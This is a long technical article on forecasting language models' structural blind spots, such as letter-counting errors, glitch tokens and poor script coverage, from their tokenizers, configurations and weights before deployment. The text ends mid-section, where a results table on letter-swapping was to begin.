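# Predicting a language model's structural blind spots from its architecture and tokenizer before deployment

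## What can be known about a model before it is used

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a score for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and runs again. Some of its mistakes come from missing knowledge, such as when it gives a made-up population for a village that its training data never mentioned. Others come from its design. Before training, engineers decide how the program splits text into pieces, how far back in the text a given layer can reach, and how many steps of computation the model can run before it must produce an answer. Each of these choices can create a *structural blind spot*, a whole class of inputs on which the model fails systematically. The choices are recorded in files that anyone who has the model can open, so in principle a careful reader could predict some of the failures in advance.

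Letter counting is the best-known case. In late April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users responded by trying "cranberry", which has three r's. One user got the answer "one", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered "two" to the same question.

If someone had examined that model's files a month earlier, what in them would have helped predict the problem with "cranberry"? OpenAI does not publish those files, but many developers release theirs, and the same question applies to any model.

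### How text becomes tokens

A model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the *tokenizer*, first cuts the text into *tokens* and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token is often a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Most modern models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which learns chunks of words from their frequency (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, and merges the most common pair into a new symbol. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary is as long as the designers want.

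In a toy sample where "her" occurs five times and "berry" four times, the pair e–r occurs nine times, more than any other, so "er" becomes a token. The most common pair is then h–er, with five occurrences, so "her" becomes a token too. If merging stops there, the tokenizer writes "her" as one number and "berry" as four, for b, er, r and y. The number for "her" doesn't show that the word contains an r, so a model can learn this only from other text.

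Real tokenizers have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries and split text in less obvious places. The tokenizer behind ChatGPT splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München", according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tokenizers also differ between developers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports nine tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" in Anthropic's Claude and five in Google's Gemini, so a spelling forecast for one model does not automatically apply to another.

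### How tokens become an answer

The model turns each token number into a list of numbers, or vector, called an *embedding*, which training adjusts. In Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google DeepMind that anyone can download, the embedding has 5,376 entries. It does not include the token's position in the text, which *position encoding* supplies. In the textbook version, the model adds a second vector that depends only on the position. Gemma and many others instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates certain vectors by an angle that grows with position, so that a comparison of two vectors reflects how far apart their tokens are. Some designs use no explicit position encoding, an option called NoPE.

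*Attention* then moves information between positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the standard definition. For the token at position i, the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and gets a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). It compares the query with the key of every token j up to and including i:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

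where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

and the result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

α(i, 1) v(1) + … + α(i, i) v(i)

The weights are positive and add up to one, so this is a weighted average. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

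A layer computes several such averages in parallel, combines them, sends every position through a small network, and adds the results to its input. Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers. Running the text through all of them once is called a *forward pass*, and it produces one next token. The number of layers does not depend on how hard the question is, so if the model has to answer immediately, it gets 60 rounds of computation whether it is answering "2 + 2" or producing the first digit of a long product.

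*Written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, is the way around this. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Boman (2026) notes in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that later passes depend on the stored tokens, not on the characters shown on screen. Once the model has written out "cranberry" letter by letter, later passes can use nine separate letters instead of a couple of tokens that don't show its spelling. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta covers the formal bounds on what a model can compute with and without such steps.

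### What there is to inspect, and when

Before training, there is a tokenizer and a *configuration*, the settings that define the architecture. These are some of the entries for Gemma 4 31B, from a copy of the file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models:

| Field | Value | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| `num_hidden_layers` | 60 | rounds of computation per forward pass |
| `sliding_window` | 1,024 | reach, in tokens, of the local layers |
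| `max_position_embeddings` | 262,144 | longest input the design allows for |
| `rope_theta` | 10,000 (local), 1,000,000 (global) | how slowly the rotations turn with position |
| `vocab_size` | 262,144 | number of distinct tokens |

Gemma 4's layer schedule and the way its tokenizer handles numbers could both be known before training began. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a pattern of five local layers followed by one global layer that can attend to the whole text, repeated ten times. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) adds that the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, which rules out some arithmetic failures that depend on numbers being split into uneven chunks.

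Attention layouts vary, so each model's has to be checked separately. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven leading open-weight models as of September 2026. K2-Horizon uses full attention throughout, MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 windowed layers and 10 global ones, and others include layers that compress earlier tokens into a running state. All eleven have some way to retrieve an individual earlier token.

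It is hard to tell from a configuration how good a model will be. Gemma 4 31B is built much like its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, but it scores 80.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the older model scored 29.1. The two configurations alone would not have justified predicting that gain. Raschka guesses that training data and training recipe account for much of it, since the design changed less than the scores did, but Google released no experiment that would isolate their effects, and written reasoning also complicates the comparison.

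After training, an inspector can also examine the weights for vocabulary entries whose embeddings barely moved, or replace an internal value at a chosen layer and watch the output change. Above all, the inspector can run the model. By this point, replacing a bad tokenizer takes substantial computation, though less than it used to. LMU Munich reports that a conversion method published in *Nature* makes an existing model read bytes, the basic units of computer storage (roughly one per letter), with under one percent of the usual training.

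The operator's settings also need checking before release, though people forget them. The same weights can pass or fail a task depending on whether the operator turns on written reasoning, connects a tool such as a code interpreter, or caps the input length. A pre-experiment in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) put five letter-counting questions to six models, 100 times each per setting. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with it on. GPT-5.4's correct counts of the w's in the made-up word "waspbewwy" rose from 0 to 100 out of 100.

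The two Claude models in that experiment scored 100% with reasoning on or off, because with it off they mostly spelled the word out in the visible answer. So "reasoning off" does not mean the same thing at every company.

Sometimes the operator chooses which model answers. In September 2026 a video spread of ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. The voice mode also told the user that it was running on GPT-6. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* that, as an OpenAI employee explained, it was running an older model, which could have delegated the question to a stronger one but didn't. A forecast based on GPT-6's files would therefore have been about the wrong system.

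The tokenizer also affects how many words fit within a model's input limit. TinyLlama, a small open model, accepts 2,048 tokens. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, measured 1.34 tokens per word for text in Latin script and 22.60 for Kannada, a script of southern India. At those rates, TinyLlama can accept about 1,528 words of English or 91 words of Kannada.

The tokenizer is a separate file, so someone can ship the wrong one. *KinyaMed* (2026), which deals with medical models for languages that have little training data, recommends a start-up check that compares the vocabulary size with the expected value and measures how often a fixed test sentence produces the "unknown" token. The check takes little effort, and without it a service with the wrong tokenizer would appear to be working.

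### Four causes that look alike

A wrong count could have at least four causes, and they call for different remedies. The count alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

The architecture may be unable to express the task, meaning that no setting of the weights would solve it. This is called a limit of *expressivity*. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes a proof of such a limit by Binghui Peng and colleagues. Their task was to combine facts, such as giving the birth date of Chopin's father after being told who his father was and when that man was born. A one-layer model cannot do this in general if it has fewer parameters than the number of bits needed to represent the questions. Deployed models have more layers, and the group needed separate arguments for deeper models. A tokenizer can impose a cruder version of the same limit. If it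 maps every word of an unfamiliar script to one "unknown" token, the model receives the same input for each word and cannot learn to tell them apart.

In other cases a solution exists but training does not find it, which is a problem of *learnability*. Quanta Magazine also reports that Nouha Dziri's team trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model did very well on new problems of the kinds it had practised, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit products. It got only 2% right on four-digit by three-digit products, so it had learned something narrower than multiplication. There are only about 8.1 million such products (9,000 times 900), and a model with billions of parameters has room for a table of them, so the architecture was hardly the obstacle.

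A solution can also work at the lengths seen in training but break on longer inputs, a failure of *length generalization*. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 20 digits and then tested them on 100 digits. The ordinary version was about 3% accurate, while a version with extra position information attached to each digit reached 98%. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly says that RoPE ties a model to the lengths it saw in training.

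Finally, a model may lack a skill because its training data never required it. In 2026, GPT-5.5 answered the letter-counting question correctly for "strawberry", a well-known failure for the previous two years, but incorrectly for "cranberry", which had received no such attention. TechRadar suspects that developers fixed specific cases. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) offers screenshots as evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question. Screenshots and a journalist's suspicion are weak evidence, but a model that had learned to count letters in general would have answered correctly for both words.

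Boman shows that miscounting the r's in "cranberry" need not be an expressivity failure. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, so if a tokenizer cuts the word into "cran" and "berry", the model only has to add 1 and 2. Because the vocabulary is finite, a table could list the letter counts for every token. For Gemma's 262,144 tokens and 26 letters, it would have about 6.8 million entries, which is small compared with the model's 30.7 billion parameters. A nine-letter word is also too short for length to be an obstacle. The remaining explanations are training and data, and small open models do seem never to have learned to count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was.

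The tokenizer still matters, but less directly than the popular explanation suggests: it makes character-level skills harder to learn. When researchers converted the open model Olmo 3 to read bytes, its score on character tasks rose from 54.3 to 78.1, a large gain but well short of solving the problem, according to 何 (2026), in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*.

More tokens don't always mean more errors, either. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted the items in lists. Lists of random strings used roughly four times as many tokens per item as the comparison lists, yet every model counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The random items were also easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't show that tokenization has no effect on counting. It does rule out forecasting errors with the simple rule that more tokens mean more errors, which many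 people would have used.

### What makes a forecast count

*CharBench* (2025), a test set for character tasks, calls it a "common conjecture" that models miscount letters because they work on pieces of words. People arrived at that conjecture after the miscounts were famous, which makes it a *retrodiction*, an explanation fitted to a known result. This one is partly true, but retrodictions are too easy to accept. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 got "waspbewwy" right 0 times out of 100, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got it right 100 times out of 100. Both models work on tokens, so the conjecture fits both scores equally well and would not have helped anyone choose between the two models.

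A forecast must be specific enough to be proved wrong. It must define a class of inputs closely enough that a stranger could generate more of them, give the threshold at which the trouble starts and the failure rate beyond it, and be dated before the test. For example, a forecaster might write, "On made-up words of eight to twelve letters, this model will miscount at least half the time when the target letter occurs three times or more, and less than a tenth of the time when it occurs once or twice. Written on March 1, for a test of 500 words on March 15." The forecaster should also specify the settings (no tools, reasoning off) and the exact version, because companies update models without changing their names, as *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* points out.

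Published predictions tend to be incomplete. Boman states three hypotheses about letter counting and reports no results yet, so the predictions come before the evidence, as they should. One is that accuracy falls as words get longer or repeat the target letter more often, after controlling for token count and familiarity. But it includes no threshold or rate, so any drop, from one percentage point to a collapse, would count as a success.

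Pramod's prediction about TinyLlama is much more precise. The model's tokenizer splits any character missing from its vocabulary into raw bytes, three for each character of an Indian script. Its vocabulary contains no characters from Odia, the script of the Indian state of Odisha, so the number of tokens per Odia word should equal the number of bytes per word, 18.1. Pramod measured 18.02. The prediction can be calculated from the tokenizer and a sample of text, without the model's weights or a graphics card.

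However, the paper predicts only a token count. Pramod says outright that it does not measure the loss in accuracy. The prediction and its confirmation appear in the same document, so outsiders have no earlier record to check. Predicting how often TinyLlama gives wrong answers in Odia is a separate forecast that still lacks a failure rate.

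## Finding tokens and scripts the model never learned to read

Pramod's calculation for Odia needed only a tokenizer and some text, so the tokenizer is a good place to start an inspection. A few minutes of checks on a laptop can reveal scripts that the vocabulary doesn't cover and likely *under-trained tokens*, which are vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in training. People call an under-trained token a *glitch token* when it makes the model behave oddly.

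Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins first documented glitch tokens systematically in 2023, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). They found tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat, of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" became the best known. Such tokens exist because developers usually train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller sample of text than the model gets. A string that is frequent in that sample can become a token even if it may not appear in the model's training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo traced several such tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to single documents. For example, "Ostschwizertütsch" came from one file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

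### Checking the tokenizer alone

The first test is a round trip, which converts each vocabulary entry's number to text, feeds the text back into the tokenizer, and checks whether the same number comes out. If it doesn't, the entry is unreachable, meaning ordinary text cannot produce it. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 unreachable emoji entries in Cohere's Command R models. These mostly waste space, but an unreachable entry can also point to a configuration error. The test exposed one in Google's Gemma, whose tokenizer was splitting up HTML tags that had their own entries, and Google released a fix.

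The round trip doesn't work on entries that hold only part of a character, so these need a separate list. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, stores each character as one to four bytes, and many tokenizers merge bytes without regard to where a character ends. A check for missing single bytes is also useful. Valid UTF-8 uses 243 of the 256 possible byte values. StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks one of those 243 and inserts the end-of-document marker wherever that byte occurs.

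The next tokens to check are leftovers from byte-pair encoding, which keeps the intermediate pieces of its merges. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains "TheNitrome", a step on the way to the username "TheNitromeFan". A long entry contained in an even longer one may be a token the model never learned, and finding it doesn't require the model's weights. Land and Bartolo tried this on the tokenizer that Anthropic had published for Claude 2. Some of their candidates caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

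### Counting bytes on each script

The last check needs sample text in every language the model will serve. Most current tokenizers fall back on bytes, as TinyLlama's does, and the share of fallback bytes among all tokens shows how much of a script the vocabulary is missing. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured this share for three recent open models on the same samples of public text:

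| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Chinese (web) | 0.44% | 0.79% | 2.16% |
| Thai | 0.063% | 13.4% | 0.29% |
| Hebrew | 0.22% | 12.3% | 43.9% |
| Kannada | 1.98% | 46.0% | 38.6% |
| Armenian | 9.84% | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Vocabulary size is a poor substitute for this measurement. MiniCPM5 has the smallest vocabulary of the three (about 131,000 entries, against 200,000 for MiniMax), yet it covers Thai and MiniMax doesn't.

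The share can also understate the problem. MiniMax has no entry for any Burmese character, but its fallback share on Burmese is only 53.9%. Zhang and colleagues also report 1.47 bytes per token, which probably explains the low share. A Burmese character takes three bytes, so at that rate it becomes about two tokens. These are presumably a two-byte fragment and a single byte, and only the single byte counts towards the share. Anyone using the measure should report bytes per token next to it.

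Tokenizers tend to cover a script either well or very badly. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) scored 169 scripts on four tokenizers and found two clusters, with scripts tokenized at the byte level in one of them. A single tokenizer can still cover a script partially. TinyLlama's tokenizer has entries for 24% of Bengali's characters, and 40.3% of the tokens it produces on Bengali text are raw bytes.

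### Why the usual alarm stays silent

The unknown-token rate, the routine test for a bad tokenizer, is always zero for a tokenizer that can fall back on bytes, because it can encode any input, even random noise. Pramod found that TinyLlama's rate on Odia is 0.0%, even though 93.6% of the tokens are raw bytes with no lexical content and the rest are spaces, digits and punctuation.

A low number of tokens per word can also mislead. mBERT, an older multilingual model without byte fallback, uses 1.10 tokens per word on Odia, its lowest figure for any script in Pramod's study. The figure is low because the tokenizer replaces nearly every word with the unknown marker, which makes up 87.9% of its output. A model can in principle learn to read bytes, but it can't learn to tell apart words that have all become the same marker. MuRIL, whose vocabulary was built for Indian languages, uses 1.59 tokens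 per Odia word and produces neither bytes nor unknown markers. Tokens per word should therefore be reported with the unknown rate and the byte share.

The unknown rate catches a failure that few other checks detect. *KinyaMed* describes a model loaded from a directory that contained no tokenizer files. The software raised no error and supplied a vocabulary of five tokens. Every word became "unknown", and the model answered with its class prior, roughly the answer it would give with no input. The probabilities were well formed, and the same input always got the same answer. The problem was mistaken for bad training until the results contradicted an earlier record.

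The start-up check described earlier catches this because the model's vocabulary should have had about 250,000 entries and the loaded tokenizer had five. Testing whether the answer survives a small change in the input would not catch it, because the model would give the same prior both times.

### Does poor coverage make a model worse?

Pramod measured tokenizers but didn't test models' answers. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) built a tokenizer for 22 Indian languages that needs 1.65 tokens per Odia word, compared with 10.51 for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 4. They then trained two models of about a billion parameters, one with each tokenizer, on the same data and with equal computation.

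The new model with Llama 4's tokenizer averaged 38.8% on tests in Indian languages, and the new model with Rana and colleagues' tokenizer averaged 39.4%. The small difference suggests that coverage doesn't govern accuracy. Rana and colleagues also put their tokenizer into an existing Llama 3.2 model and trained it further. That model averaged 57% on a smaller set of tests, and the original averaged 58%. Their tokenizer did improve speed, with output throughput 44% higher in the comparison of the two new models.

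This is weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter. Several of the scores are close to chance, including 34.7% and 34.6% on a test with three possible answers, and a test that neither model can do can't show which is better. The scores also don't separate Odia from languages such as Hindi, which Llama 4's tokenizer handles well, at 1.83 tokens per word. But this is the only direct test here of whether coverage predicts accuracy, and the prediction did badly.

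Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. They converted Qwen3.8-27B to read only bytes. The model lost almost no performance on plain English text, and its performance on Chinese recovered within a few hundred million bytes of training. A large model can evidently learn to read bytes if it gets enough text. But the scripts that a vocabulary misses usually also have little training text, so a low score in Amharic could come from the tokenizer, the shortage of text, or both, and the byte share doesn't show which.

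*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explores adding vocabulary entries for missing characters to a trained model without retraining it. The method assumes that the training data included the language, because the new entries can shorten the input but don't add knowledge of the language.

### Scoring entries from the weights

An inspector who has the model's weights can look for vocabulary entries that training did not update. A model has an input table and an output table, each with one row per vocabulary entry, though some models use a single table for both. The input table holds the embeddings. At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies its final vector by each row of the output table to get that token's score.

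Land and Bartolo's method depends on how training changes these rows. Text changes a row in the input table only when it contains that row's token. Otherwise, the row stays at its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which reduces weights slightly at every step. A very short input row may therefore belong to a token that never appeared in training.

The output table works differently, because every row takes part in every prediction. Training raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the rest. An entry that never comes next gets only downward pushes, as do all the other unused entries, and their rows end up pointing in almost the same direction. For a model with a single table, the procedure is:

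1. Collect n reference rows that are known to be unused, such as placeholders that the developers reserved, or padding rows past the end of the vocabulary.
2. Average them: u = (e(1) + … + e(n)) / n.
3. For each entry t, compute the cosine distance between its row and the average: c(t) = 1 − e(t) · u / (‖e(t)‖ ‖u‖).
4. Sort the entries and keep the 2% with the smallest distance, leaving out unreachable entries and partial characters.
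5. Ask the model to repeat each candidate, using prompts that make a normal token almost certain. Confirm the candidate if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

Suppose each row had only two numbers and u were (−3, 0). A row of (−2.9, 0.3) has a distance of 0.005 and goes to the top of the list. A row of (1, 2) has a distance of 1.45 and doesn't need to be checked. For models with separate tables, Land and Bartolo rank entries by the length of the input row instead of using reference rows, then apply the same prompting test.

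Finding reference rows takes some manual work, unless the developer plans ahead. Rana and colleagues added dummy entries to the vocabulary before training, kept them out of the training data, and used them as the reference.

Land and Bartolo tested 24 models. They typically confirmed 5–50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Some models fell well outside these ranges, with 2,450 of 2,966 candidates confirmed in Qwen1.5 32B and 6 of 1,280 in Jamba.

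The tokenizer alone doesn't determine how many under-trained tokens a model has. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokenizer and model on the same data, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7 used the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had 178. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, but was not among the confirmed tokens for GPT-2. A borrowed tokenizer is a warning sign that an inspector can spot before training starts.

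OLMo also allowed a stricter check, because its training data is public. The scores tracked how often each token occurred in that data, from never to billions of times. Land and Bartolo then prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, and 191 failed. The 2% shortlist contained 175 of these (92%), so it found most of the failures with a fiftieth of the prompts. The prompting step is still necessary because 82% of the shortlist were false alarms.

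### Where the score stops working

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to newer models, and it clearly distinguished the entries that a model never encountered in training. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 padding rows that no text can select. Their median length is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary rows. In all four models they examined, the only byte entries that looked untouched were those for the 13 values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8.

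The score is much worse at telling rare tokens from common ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, row length rises with frequency but falls again for the most frequent tokens. In two of the other models, the fall starts at a lower frequency, and an estimate based on row length understated the frequency of the byte entries by a factor of 50 or more. A short row can show that the model never saw a token, but you can't tell from a row of normal length how well the model learned it.

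The check on the weights can miss a script the model has barely read. Byte entries in Qwen3.8 have had plenty of training, but mostly as pieces of rare Chinese characters, Korean syllables and emoji. They will pass the check even if the model has read very little Amharic, and the weak coverage shows up only in the tokenizer's byte count.

Unusual rows can also come from text that was too common in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* gives this explanation for clusters of objectionable vocabulary in the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

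Later detectors search by behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, noticed that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space and searched the clusters. Precision reached 99.4%, but average recall was 63.2%, so the method missed more than a third. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for entries that leave the model unsure what to write when it tries to repeat them. They measure this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities P(v):

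H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The entropy H is near zero when the model gives one token almost all the probability, and high when it spreads the probability widely. Starting from one vocabulary entry, the method uses the gradient of H to estimate which neighbouring entries would have higher entropy, tests those, and continues the search. Over ten models, the first 1,000 entries it picked contained 612 glitch tokens on average, and the next 1,000 added 368. That is about a tenth more than the best earlier method found.

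A version of this method can be used on closed models that share a tokenizer with an open one. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the embeddings of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to find strings that GPT-5 might mishandle. When asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", GPT-5 produced a Malayalam word for "people". Finke also found about 936 very short embedding vectors in gpt-oss, just under 0.5% of the 201,088 vocabulary entries listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. These belonged to reserved markers and stray bytes, which users are unlikely to type.

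### How many of the flags matter

The newest counts are far higher. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and give the length of every entry in their vocabularies. They counted an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The share ranged from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B. In Gemma 4 31B it was 13.8%, or 36,045 entries.

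Most of the increase comes from a broader definition, which includes spelling and length errors that also happen on well-trained tokens. If only repetition failures count, Gemma's total drops to 21,740. Even this standard is looser than Land and Bartolo's. They confirmed 556 entries in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues count 11,733 repetition failures in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues tested every entry, including the partial characters that Land and Bartolo leave out, and counted a single inexact answer as a failure.

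The number of glitch tokens also depends on model size. By the three-task definition, the 70B version of Llama 3.1 has 15,878 glitch tokens and the 8B version, which has the same vocabulary, has 22,026. So a forecast of glitch tokens has to specify both the test and the model.

A list of entries that a model cannot repeat is still an unusually precise forecast, because it gives the exact strings and anyone can check them in an afternoon. The harm in real use is harder to predict. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and put them into copying tasks, code and questions about named things. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. The other 29.3% caused no failures on these tasks.

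Some of the failures would be awkward in a product. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but described "fortawesome", which is a single token, as a game about building forts. An operator can estimate their exposure to such failures by searching logs, product names and database fields for the flagged strings.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the vocabulary entries themselves caused the failures. They left the text and the model unchanged and replaced each flagged token with other tokens that spell the same string. This fixed 85.1% of the failures on average and raised accuracy on the three practical tasks from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the entries do cause many of the failures. However, the 85.1% comes from searching for the replacement that worked best. Splitting each entry into the two pieces the tokenizer had merged to form it fixed only 42% of the failures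 in Qwen3.8-27B.

Removing every flagged entry can do damage. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules behind all the flagged entries in Qwen3.8-27B, the tokenizer could no longer build some good tokens that depended on those rules. For example, removing "rastructure" broke "Infrastructure", which the model had handled correctly. Overall, the share of failing entries rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

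## Forecasting spelling and arithmetic errors from token boundaries

Models also make spelling mistakes with tokens that appeared millions of times in their training data. In practice, the tokenizer is a good guide to which kinds of task will go badly, but a poor guide to which words a model will get wrong. The popular explanation for spelling mistakes is that a model receives tokens rather than the letters inside them, so it cannot count those letters. People explain mistakes in long sums the same way, because tokenizers split up numbers too. This explanation is incomplete, because otherwise a forecaster could predict the likely errors from the tokenizer alone.

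### Counting with a table

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *STOCHASTOK*, give a simple example of how a tokenizer hides the way words are spelled. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, "book" is token 3092 and "cook" is token 171691, and these numbers don't show that the words differ by one letter.

A model can still learn from other text that token 3092 contains two o's. It can then use that fact wherever the token appears because letter counts add up across tokens, as in Boman's argument about "cranberry". For a letter a and a text made of the tokens t(1) to t(n):

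count(a, text) = count(a, t(1)) + … + count(a, t(n))

ChatGPT splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München". To count the n's, a model would look up the count for each token (0, 0 and 2) and add them. For the capital M's, the counts would be 1, 0 and 1.

A table of letter counts isn't enough for every spelling task, because it leaves out the order of the letters. "Book" and "koob" have the same counts. A model needs the token's full spelling to find the last o in "book" or to swap its b and k. A list of spellings is also finite, so the architecture doesn't prevent a model from learning one, but how much of it a model learns in training is an open question.

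### What predicts a miscount

If tokens were the main obstacle to counting letters, the way a tokenizer splits a word should help predict whether the model miscounts them. *CharBench* tested this with 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and seven models from 2024 or earlier. The models were told to reply with only a number. The study then measured how strongly various properties of a string correlated with correct answers, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect negative correlation, with accuracy falling as the property increases.

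| Property of the string | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True count of the letter | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length in characters | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The number of tokens barely predicts whether an answer is right. The true count is a better predictor, but its correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in correctness. It also fails for one of the seven models, Llama 3.3 70B, where the correlation is −0.01 and length matters more.

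Part of the correlation with the true count may come from guessing. The models tended to count too low, and a model that answers "1" too often will still be right whenever the letter occurs once, as most letters in a short English word do. This could also explain why Mistral-7B scored 72% at counting here, when small models in other tests score close to chance on sets with equal numbers of ones, twos and threes. A forecast of counting accuracy has to specify the mix of true counts, because otherwise guessing "1" can make the forecast look right or wrong.

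Word length and token count are hard to separate, because longer words usually have more tokens. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, separated them for a different task, the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, where players list words that use only seven given letters. They ran 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on 58 puzzles with 2,007 different target words. For each word they recorded how often the models found it, and then used partial correlation, which estimates the relationship between two quantities after removing what a third explains. For success s, token count t and word length l, the formula is:

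r(s, t | l) = [r(s, t) − r(s, l) r(t, l)] / √[(1 − r(s, l)²)(1 − r(t, l)²)]

In the Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer, the partial correlation with success was −0.004 for token count and −0.399 for word length. Token count and word length have a correlation of 0.466. These figures imply a plain correlation of about −0.21 between token count and success. A forecaster who looked only at token count would therefore have found a relationship that word length explains almost entirely.

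The analysis tested finding words, which is a different task from counting letters, and it doesn't control for how common each word is. Long words tend to be rarer, so rarity may explain some of the effect of length. The number of tokens also mattered slightly for mid-length words. Among five-letter words, the models found 27.1% of those with one token and 21.9% of those with two.

Another result from the puzzles counts against the popular explanation. The models missed many valid words, including "data" and "papa", but none of the 39 configurations put a word with a forbidden letter in its final answer.

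### The right count inside the model

The researchers behind *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* looked inside open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to find out where the count goes missing. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read one fact from a model's internal vectors. Each probe multiplies the vector h at some layer by a learned matrix W:

z = W h

Each probe computes one score for each possible count and picks the highest. On words outside their training data, the probes recovered the correct count at the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words that the model later miscounted.

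Less of this information reaches the end of the prompt, where the model answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy there stayed below 80%. Applying the model's output table to the vectors at intermediate layers shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. The last layer of Qwen2.5-3B raised the probability of its usual answer, "1", by about 30%. In Llama 3.2 3B, whose answers are spread more evenly among the counts, the corresponding increase was 7%.

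Calling this suppression of the correct answer, as the paper does, goes a little beyond the evidence. A trained probe can extract information that the model never uses. The layer-by-layer analysis covered only prompts that the model got wrong, about 100 of them, so the wrong answer had to become the more likely one at some layer. The finding is that this happens in the late layers. A separate experiment, in which the researchers copied internal values from one prompt into another, gives some support for suppression. At one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, putting in the values from the correct prompt made the correct answer less likely.

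Even on a cautious reading, these models clearly retain information about which letters a token contains. Neither the tokenizer nor the configuration shows the tendency to answer "1", so a forecaster would have to run the trained model to discover it.

### Swapping letters

The case that the tokenizer causes errors is much stronger for tasks that depend on letter order. CUTE, a 2024 set of spelling and editing tasks, tests whether models can insert, delete, replace and swap letters. In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues used it to compare models that read bytes with models that read ordinary tokens (subword models). They trained both kinds from scratch on about the same amount of text, at five sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all of them on a mixture that included CUTE-style tasks.

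The byte models swapped letters correctly at least 99.5% of the time at every size. The subword models managed between 3.2% and 18.0%. These are the results for the largest models:

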